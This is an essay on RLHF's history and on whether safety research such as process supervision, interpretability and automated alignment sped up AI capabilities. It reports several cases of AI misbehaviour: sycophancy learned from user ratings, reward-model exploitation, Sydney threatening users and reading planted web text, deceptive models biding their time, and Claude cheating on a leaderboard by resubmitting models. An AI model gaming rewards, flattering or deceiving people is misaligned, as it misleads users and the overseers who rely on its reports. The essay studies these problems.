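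The first step, training the model to imitate examples, accounts for part of the improvement. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model that had gone through only this step about 73% of the time. The later steps made a clear difference in this experiment, although more or better examples might have narrowed the gap.

The effects on safety were mixed. When a task required the model to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better without that request and was no less biased. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues said this was perhaps its greatest limitation. During training, they had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user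 first, and they left for later work the question of when a model should refuse.

Training also made the models worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss in performance that might tempt a company to use a less aligned model. They reduced the loss by having the model continue to predict ordinary text during the third step, though some of it remained.

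This concern about the tax helps explain why safety researchers wanted the method to be good for business. Companies under pressure will skip alignment if it makes a product worse, and they are much more likely to adopt a method that makes the product better. InstructGPT also took little compute, with the final training of the largest model using 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of what GPT-3 had used. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, though a company could do both.

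### ChatGPT

Schulman had contributed to this research from the beginning, mainly through his algorithms. The simulated robots of 2017 learned with a method he developed, which limits how much a policy can change in one step. Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all used its simpler successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and four others published in 2017. He designed both methods for reinforcement learning in general, so their use in RLHF is an example of capabilities research helping safety research.

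In 2021 Schulman's team used human comparisons to train WebGPT, a model that searched the internet and answered questions with references. He and his colleagues then played a leading part in building ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and called a "sibling" of InstructGPT. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data. The trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, as in the earlier work. People dispute how much of ChatGPT's success was due to human feedback, because it was also built on a newer model than GPT-3 and the public could use it free of charge in a simple chat window.

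The people in charge changed several times before ChatGPT. Amodei managed the first project, Irving brought the method to language, Christiano made it reliable, and Lowe and Leike applied it to what customers wanted. Amodei, Irving and Christiano had left OpenAI by the time ChatGPT appeared. None of the three had to decide to turn a safety experiment into a mass-market product, since each handed over a method that was a little closer to one. The project's purpose changed more than any one person's job did, so this is only partly a case of role drift.

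### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer always train a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes several alternatives, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is probably the best known. DPO relies on the formula for the best compromise between score and penalty. If a policy is the ideal one for some reward, the reward can be worked out from the policy: it equals $\beta \ln(\pi/\rho)$, plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

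$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}, \qquad s_i = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\rho(y_i \mid x)}$$

The developer can then adjust the language model directly to predict people's choices. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a judgement of whether each response is good or bad, not a comparison of two responses.

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. Sometimes an AI model compares the responses instead, guided by written principles. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, which is cheaper than asking people and harder to fool. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model (January 2025) largely with such checks, but still used reward models based on preferences to make it helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation. Human judgement remains most useful for tasks that have no answer to check.

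### Problems the researchers expected to remain

Human feedback rewards what looks good to the judge, and a policy may learn to look good more easily than it learns to do the job. Researchers have known about this weakness since the robot hand. InstructGPT had a mild version of it. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the contractors, whom they had told to value humility, were rewarding hedged answers.

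In a more serious case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. People often like to hear that they are right, so they may give high ratings to answers that do them no good.

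OpenAI trained InstructGPT to suit the preferences of its contractors, who followed the company's instructions and judged responses to prompts from its customers. The contractors mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or South-East Asia, and they agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the researchers usually had just one person judge each set of responses. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that the model reflected human values in general.

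None of this work solved the problems that Christiano had worried about in 2015. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to move on to tasks that people can't easily evaluate, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. OpenAI's researchers began this in 2021 by having a model summarise whole books in stages, so that people could check short sections without reading the whole book. Ouyang and colleagues said that their approach did not address problems that arise only when AI systems surpass people.

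Christiano also worried about a problem that even perfect judges would not solve. A reward model scores behaviour, so a system whose goals match its users' goals gets the same score as one that is only waiting for an opportunity to act against them, as long as the two behave alike. He thought more advanced training might help, for example by searching for unusual situations in which a system behaves badly and training it on those. But the search has to find such a situation before the system encounters it in the real world.

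## How much did the work on human feedback speed up AI?

Paul Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which his research had helped produce. He wrote that he still stood behind his work on human feedback from 2017 to 2020 and doubted that it had sped up AI much. Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion in extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Their exchange is useful because both men put numbers on their claims.

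### Christiano's case for the work

Christiano thought researchers should solve basic problems before harder ones. In 2017 an alignment researcher could warn that RLHF would fail in some subtle way, but few people would listen, because nobody had built such a system or seen the failure. He also thought people would learn more about the risks by building and studying the system than by arguing. Much of the earlier alignment research had tackled problems that matter only if learning from human judgement takes an impractical amount of feedback, so it was worth finding out whether it did.

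The work helped prepare for debate and recursive reward modelling, and it also gave researchers practical experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that some of those plans were not much more complicated than RLHF, and that engineers get complicated things working in small steps. He argued that if alignment researchers avoided everything that might make AI useful, they would be bad at putting their ideas into practice when it mattered.

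He did not claim that all research on RLHF helps. Researchers should still have to show that a project addresses a serious failure, such as a model giving an answer that it can identify as false.

### His answers to the objections

The most common complaint was that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened the development of dangerous systems. Christiano answered that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because a company could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers. He added that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small.

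He also disliked slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them. The comparison is a little unfair, since painful taxes hurt people immediately, while hardly anyone in 2020 depended on a chatbot. His stronger reply was a version of the overhang argument, that if people underestimate AI for longer, they will invest more suddenly once they notice what it can do. He would rather the first training run to produce a world-changing system cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for spending to jump suddenly. He thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of a delay.

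Some critics said RLHF hides problems by training a model to look well behaved. Christiano accepted that some bad outputs look fine, but said researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, or deliberately train one with a weak judge and check its work with a stronger judge. He thought that without RLHF, companies would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes.

Others thought RLHF was more dangerous than imitation, since a model trained to get high ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them. He suspected that the difference in danger was small if the two models were equally useful, but he called the question complicated and wanted experiments.

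Christiano took more seriously the objection that training on human judgements can never produce safe advanced AI. If that is true, RLHF was not a first step towards anything, and most of its benefits disappear. He didn't think anyone had shown it to be true. He thought the existing arguments could justify a 50% probability that a trained system would end up deceiving its developers, but not a 90% probability.

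### A few days in four years

Long after he wrote the post, Christiano added a footnote estimating his own influence. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during 2017–2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

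The numbers are consistent. If "a few tenths" means 0.3%, then

$$0.003 \times 4 \times 365 \approx 4.4 \text{ days.}$$

At 0.2% the speedup is about three days, and at 0.5% about a week. The calculation assumes that the field reached its position at the end of 2020 four days early and then continued at its usual pace. If his work also made later progress faster, for example by attracting investors, the true speedup is higher.

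A hundred people who each added 0.3% would together account for 30% of the field's progress. That share is large but not absurd, because a few laboratories made many of the main advances.

Christiano called the estimate a wild guess, and it covers only his own part in the work. If ten people had each had as large an effect as he did, and those effects simply added up, then by his estimate the group would have brought powerful AI about six weeks closer, rather than a few days.

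### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka instead estimated the effect of the product, ChatGPT. He argued that it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, on top of the effect of GPT-3.

Christiano thought this was far too much. AI investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, better chips and the success of transformers. He said that if each of these received credit on Habryka's scale, the total would come to 100,000% of what needed explaining.

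Habryka then showed how he had reached his figure. He guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, that this could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded:

$$\$200\text{–}500 \text{ billion} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = \$50\text{–}125 \text{ billion}$$

ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product of recent years.

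Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. As a share of Habryka's total, $10 billion is only 2–5%, and he said he was probably happy to agree with that. He also corrected his own objection. When many independent causes affect a total, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. A hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion in either direction produce a typical variation of

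$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100 \text{ billion dollars,}$$

not $1,000 billion. So there was room for many effects as large as the one Habryka claimed.

Another commenter thought the total was too high. The commenter calculated that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, although each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share, or make it harder to believe that ChatGPT had attracted that much.

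Later figures suggest Habryka's guess was not outlandish. According to Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so money had moved towards the kind of system OpenAI was building. The figures don't show how much of this was due to ChatGPT, or to RLHF in particular.

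### From dollars to weeks

Agreement about money did not produce agreement about time, as the table shows.

| What happened | Whose estimate | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5% more investment, in one year only | Christiano | Less than a week |
| 2–5% more investment in total | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| OpenAI released ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
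| OpenAI released ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more money for one year would save about 1 to 2.5 weeks. Christiano's figure is lower, perhaps because he expected extra money to achieve less than the money already being spent. This seems right in the short run, when good researchers and chips are scarce.

The increase might also be permanent. Suppose that investment doubles every year, and that ChatGPT raised it by 2–5% from then on. Investment would then reach each level earlier by

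$$\log_2(1.02) \approx 0.029 \text{ years} \approx 1.5 \text{ weeks} \quad \text{to} \quad \log_2(1.05) \approx 0.070 \text{ years} \approx 3.7 \text{ weeks.}$$

This is close to Christiano's range for ChatGPT. If investment doubled only every two years, the gain would be twice as large, because normal growth would take longer to make up the difference.

Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thought this money was unusually harmful. Much of it would go to companies trying to build general AI, so he guessed that each dollar sped up general AI three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka raised his estimate further to account for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

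Habryka and Christiano both gave figures for ChatGPT's effect, not for RLHF's alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought OpenAI could have had a similar success without RLHF.

### What made ChatGPT succeed?

Habryka first said that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This was wrong, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a later and considerably better series of models. Comparing two models from that series is fairer. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and the model-written answers that reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

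Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second model was better by a "real but modest" amount. Others in the discussion relied on their own impressions. One had found text-davinci-002 poor at conversation and ChatGPT much better on the day it came out, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003.

The comparison also may not isolate the effect of human feedback. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, and text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, though without reinforcement learning. If that earlier training counts as human-feedback research, the difference between the models shows only what reinforcement learning added.

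Later evidence mostly supports Christiano on the quality of answers. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities published LIMA, a model trained on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. However, LIMA started from a different pretrained model, and a few hundred test questions can't show how well a product would work for millions of users.

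OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 support his related claim that RLHF does little to increase the abilities most relevant to risk. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards.

Avoiding bad answers may have mattered more to OpenAI than improving good ones. Habryka argued that RLHF lets a company control a model's behaviour much more finely and stop it from saying things that cause a scandal. Christiano thought that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. Both explanations have some merit. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work that it had not trained with RLHF. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because people complained that it wrote convincing nonsense. ChatGPT also made things up, but it was more careful in tone and refused many harmful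 requests.

In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found a better test in the chatbot Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the best alternative to RLHF had produced a chatbot that no company could sell.

Others in the discussion blamed careless training. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002, which also had no reinforcement learning, did not. Sydney could also read web pages, so users could plant text for it to find. Microsoft confirmed in March that Sydney had been running on an early version of GPT-4, but this didn't settle how Microsoft had trained it. By then Microsoft had shortened conversations, which removed much of the worst behaviour, and it kept the product. Habryka was therefore too quick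 to call Sydney "economically unviable", and the episode is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

Christiano thought the free chat window mattered more, since the earlier models were mostly for programmers. OpenAI had sold versions of InstructGPT since January 2022 without causing as much public excitement as ChatGPT did. Habryka quoted an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users after two months, but that figure doesn't show why it was so popular.

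ChatGPT probably needed both a convenient interface and a model that behaved well enough for the public. If so, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. One person in the discussion illustrated this with the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone. Each founder's counterfactual effect is the company's whole value, so their effects add up to 200% of that value.

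### Would other laboratories have used it?

Habryka argued that no rival laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT was released, except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He said a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, but it had been two and a half years, which makes the rivals look even slower.

DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's leaders, had run the first language experiments at OpenAI, so anyone who excludes Anthropic because of its staff should probably discount Sparrow too.

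Researchers with no such connection had begun similar work. In 2019, the year of OpenAI's first results with language, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on signs of approval in people's conversations, and Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a program to write summaries using a reward learned from human ratings. Both groups worked on a small scale and already had access to OpenAI's 2017 paper. Their work makes it likely that others would have found the method, but it doesn't make it likely that a large company would have funded it as early as OpenAI did.

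InstructGPT then showed companies that human feedback could help a model match one with about 100 times as many parameters. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a response from the time, recommended the work for this reason even to people interested only in capabilities. Rivals moved quickly after ChatGPT, and in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, trained with more than a million human comparisons. In the same month, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

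Christiano gave John Schulman as an example of someone who would have built ChatGPT anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have refused to build ChatGPT if someone had convinced him that RLHF would help sell AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

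### If others would have done it anyway

Habryka also accused Christiano's side of inconsistency. He said that people had defended RLHF research in earlier conversations as important work that might not otherwise happen, and that after ChatGPT they said somebody would have done it anyway. Habryka acknowledged that he might be misremembering what Christiano himself had said, and Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF.

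As with the scaling laws, the harm and the benefit are both smaller if others would soon have done the same work. Another critic concluded that the research must have been either neutral or harmful. Christiano answered that most science and engineering only makes things happen sooner, but that this still matters.

He was right, but his defence needs something more. Suppose that the work brought the safety benefits forward by $t_b$ years and the commercial effects forward by $t_h$ years, and that each year was worth $b$ in benefit or $h$ in harm. The net effect is

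$$b\,t_b - h\,t_h.$$

If the two periods are equal, the research was good if $b$ is greater than $h$ and bad if $b$ is smaller. How soon others would have followed affects only how good or bad it was. But Christiano believed the periods were very different. OpenAI's safety team did the work years before it mattered commercially, so alignment researchers gained several years. Companies would have developed RLHF quickly themselves once it became valuable to them, so they gained only a short time.

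This is a good argument, but Christiano's admission that most of the follow-up research had to wait for models better than GPT-3 weakens it. If those early years produced little that depended on RLHF, $t_b$ was long but $b$ was small.

The answer also depends on whether one imagines history without ChatGPT's release or without the research on human feedback. Christiano said that the public would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came less than four months after ChatGPT. This is reasonable if OpenAI had only withheld ChatGPT. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so without the research GPT-4 would have been a different product too.

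On this evidence, a popular chatbot would probably have arrived within a year of ChatGPT even without RLHF, though its answers would have been less polite. Developers already had ways to train on highly rated answers, and the underlying models were improving quickly. The delay to powerful AI would have been shorter, because laboratories would have kept training larger models. Christiano's estimate of a few days is plausible for his own contribution. For the whole line of research, several weeks is a better guess, and a few months would not be surprising.

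### What the estimates leave out

Habryka worried more about who had joined the race than about the weeks by which AI had been sped up. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the small laboratories that had led the field, and that governments would find AI harder to regulate now that both companies were committed to it. Someone else replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and that sudden advances might alarm the public into supporting regulation. An estimate in dollars leaves out these possible effects on regulation.

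How much harm a lost week does also depends on when it is lost. Christiano pointed out that few people were working to reduce the risks of AI in 2018. If his work made ChatGPT and everything after it arrive a week earlier, the world lost a week when few people were working on safety, and had just as long to respond once it was paying attention. But if ChatGPT's success also shortened the time between the public noticing AI and powerful AI arriving, the lost weeks came when many more people were working on safety.

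In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen admired Christiano's honesty but thought he was "only partially facing up" to the consequences of his work. Nielsen wrote that newspapers would still be giving AI a few lines on an inside page if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 because users taught it to post abuse. He compared alignment methods to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. On this view, all practical alignment work makes AI easier to sell and more attractive to investors and governments, so counting the effect of a single method misses most of the problem. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he went further and argued that much alignment work, though well meant, hastens catastrophic capabilities.

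Nielsen's comparison explains why companies want reliable systems, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped without RLHF. He also saw a drawback to refusing to do such work, since nobody can build a safe system without it.

Christiano and Habryka were arguing about a chatbot's behaviour and popularity in early 2023, so their estimates also leave out a later use of reinforcement learning. From 2024, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others used it to train language models to reason at length, mainly on problems whose answers a computer could check, and this made the models much more capable. This was not RLHF, but researchers already had several years' experience of applying reinforcement learning to large language models, much of it from the work on human feedback.

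## Which other safety research made AI systems more capable?

Safety research other than RLHF also made AI systems more capable. The closest parallel to RLHF also came from OpenAI. Researchers there rewarded a model for each correct step of its reasoning, partly because they thought this was safer, and found that the model solved more problems. Other cases are smaller or harder to trace.

### Rewarding each step

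A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by bad reasoning, for example when two mistakes cancel out. Under outcome supervision, developers reward the model only for its final answer, so they sometimes reward bad reasoning. Some alignment researchers worried that a more capable system trained this way would get good results in ways nobody would have approved. They preferred process supervision, in which people judge every step.

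In 2022 a DeepMind team that included Geoffrey Irving compared the two methods on primary-school maths and found that they produced about equally accurate answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), whose co-authors included Jan Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, used harder problems and far more human feedback.

A version of GPT-4 without RLHF generated solutions to competition problems, and paid labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly gave the labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong answer, because labels on these improved the model the most.

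The finished reward model estimated the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ was correct. Its score for a solution with $T$ steps was the probability that every step was correct:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 0.90. If one of them falls to 20%, the score drops to about 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

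For each test problem, GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model picked one. With process supervision, the reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems. The researchers also tested 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 attempts at each. Process supervision got 72.9% right, outcome supervision got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

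Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people can follow and endorse. They also said it had a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method performed better, and hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it. But their introduction begins with the logical mistakes that models make, so safety was probably only one of their motives.

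It is not clear how much this work contributed to later reasoning models. Hunter Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose between solutions. They did not train GPT-4 against it, which they called a "natural next step". Lightman and Karl Cobbe also worked on o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, but OpenAI has not published how it rewarded o1's reasoning.

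While developing its R1 model, DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but gave up, because steps were hard to define and judge and a model could learn to exploit the reward model. It relied instead on automatic checks that mostly rewarded correct final answers, the approach that process supervision was meant to improve on. So process supervision was not necessary for building a reasoning model, though experience with it may have helped OpenAI build one first.

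Other researchers took up process supervision for its results in mathematics. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaced the expensive human labels with automatic ones. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics, to train a checker of written proofs. The claim that process supervision is safer is still open to dispute. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a reward model for steps is itself a trained model, which another model can learn to fool.

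### Induction heads and a rival to the transformer

Interpretability has a better-documented link to capabilities research, but a weaker effect. In 2022 Catherine Olsson, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, which they presented as a step towards making large models safer. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt, the ability that had made GPT-3 useful.

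That December, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the finding to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary, and its computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. However, state space models had been worse than transformers at language.

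To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two puzzles related to induction heads. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, it had to remember several pairs of tokens and complete one of them. Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do what these puzzles require:

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

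$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three transformed copies of the input, and $\odot$ multiplies them number by number. The "shift" part stores the last few tokens. When it detects the first half of a pair, multiplying by $V$ passes the second half to the "diagonal" part, which stores it. When the first half appears again, multiplying by $Q$ releases the second half.

The table gives the results. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

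| Design | Marker puzzle | Pairs puzzle | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers outperformed it, with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces, an older design, reached 19.8 with the same two layers added, so the idea from interpretability made little difference in the best-performing models.

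### Should researchers publish such findings?

H3 helped start an argument about whether to keep interpretability research secret. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* reported that the work on induction heads was a core motivation for two capabilities papers, as their authors had confirmed. It recommended showing fundamental discoveries to a few trusted people first and freely publishing work that posed less risk.

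Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that what researchers chose to work on mattered more than whether they published it, and that secrecy would keep out academics the field needed. Another contributor, Lucius, thought interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was still primitive. He believed anyone who understood language models well enough to align them could probably also make them far more capable.

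Commenters on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3 and its successor Hyena, debated whether capabilities or safety researchers gain more from a discovery that both can use. One critic said capabilities researchers do, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. He wanted interpretability researchers to study models' values rather than how models work in general. Another commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more adds little, whereas a single workable alignment method could be enormously valuable.

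Another commenter said that no improvement credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. This is less convincing now than in 2023. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later co-created Mamba, a better-known state space model, and companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Still, work on state space models began before anyone described induction heads, so Anthropic's share of the credit is probably small. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which defends the field, lists better state space models among its achievements.

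### A safety test that developers adopted

Researchers can also repurpose benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. They hoped it would allow "realistic scalable oversight experiments", in which people try to get the truth from an AI system that knows more than they do. For example, a researcher could test whether watching two systems debate helps a non-specialist choose the right answer.

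Developers used GPQA to show how much science their models knew. Anthropic reported a score when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, and OpenAI used GPQA to compare o1 with human experts that September. The test gave companies a target, but they had many others, so it is unlikely to have sped up AI much.

GPQA is also one of the benchmarks that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) criticise in *Safetywashing*. They use the word to mean presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped create the competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used, so he knew how readily developers adopt a hard test.

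Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale, then calculated a capabilities score for each model using the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

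| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
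| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first five benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the safety benchmarks they studied.

However, a correlation across models doesn't show that working on a benchmark makes AI more capable. Researchers can control for general ability by applying two safety methods to the same model and comparing the results. Ren and colleagues accepted this but said that people stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. The sample of models was also fairly small, and some were closely related.

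The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more technical problem in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the work. *Safetywashing* suggested that a benchmark's "slope" mattered as well as its correlation with capability, but never properly explained the term. If three models score 50.1%, 50.2% and 50.3%, in order of capability, the correlation is perfect, yet making models more capable has barely helped. A safety method aimed at the remaining failures could still make a large difference.

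Ren and others followed their own advice in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. It checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. In their tests, larger models knew more but were not more honest.

### Automated alignment research

By 2026 AI systems could do some of this research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and weakness to jailbreaks. For each fault, five copies of Claude spent up to two days reading earlier research, proposing training methods, testing each method for about half an hour on a single chip, and sharing the results on a leaderboard.

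They measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark. Raising a score from 60% to 90%, for instance, closes 75% of the gap. They combined the benchmarks for each fault by multiplying the $n$ fractions together and taking the $n$th root, so a method scored zero for a fault if it left even one of that fault's benchmarks unimproved.

Claude made progress on all ten faults, and its best methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, according to Anthropic, Claude closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and Claude's figure was the best of many attempts. The study's researchers also caught Claude cheating in 39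 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

This procedure does not require safety benchmarks. Given mathematics tests instead, the same agents could search for ways to make a model better at mathematics. Chen and colleagues published their code. Their capabilities check rejected only methods that made a model less capable, so a method that improved both safety and capability would have passed.

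Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) probably gave rival companies little that they lacked, because its safety researchers were borrowing from capabilities research. It says that the most advanced models were already helping to develop their successors, and asks whether they could help alignment researchers in the same way.

Chen and colleagues warned that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that much of alignment consists of vague tasks whose results people struggle to check. Automated researchers could make the same mistake repeatedly and leave people wrongly confident that a system was safe, whereas a mistake that stops a model from solving maths problems is much easier to notice.

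### What makes the difference

Safety research has improved capabilities most when it gave developers a better way to train or select models for work that customers already wanted. RLHF did this for following instructions, and process supervision for mathematics. Discoveries about how transformers work in general can also help people design better models, but only after much more research. Training a model to resist jailbreaks, or removing information about dangerous viruses from it, does not help it write programs or prove theorems.

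The researcher's motive is a poor guide to whether a project will speed AI up or only make it safer. It is more useful to ask whether a company that cared nothing about safety would want the result. If it would, the research is likely to speed AI up and others may well do it anyway, but it is also the research companies are most likely to use. Companies need some other reason to adopt a method that only makes a model safer, such as a law or the fear of a scandal. Even then, Nielsen's objection to practical alignment work applies, since a company that was holding back a powerful model for fear of misuse may release it once the model resists jailbreaks.

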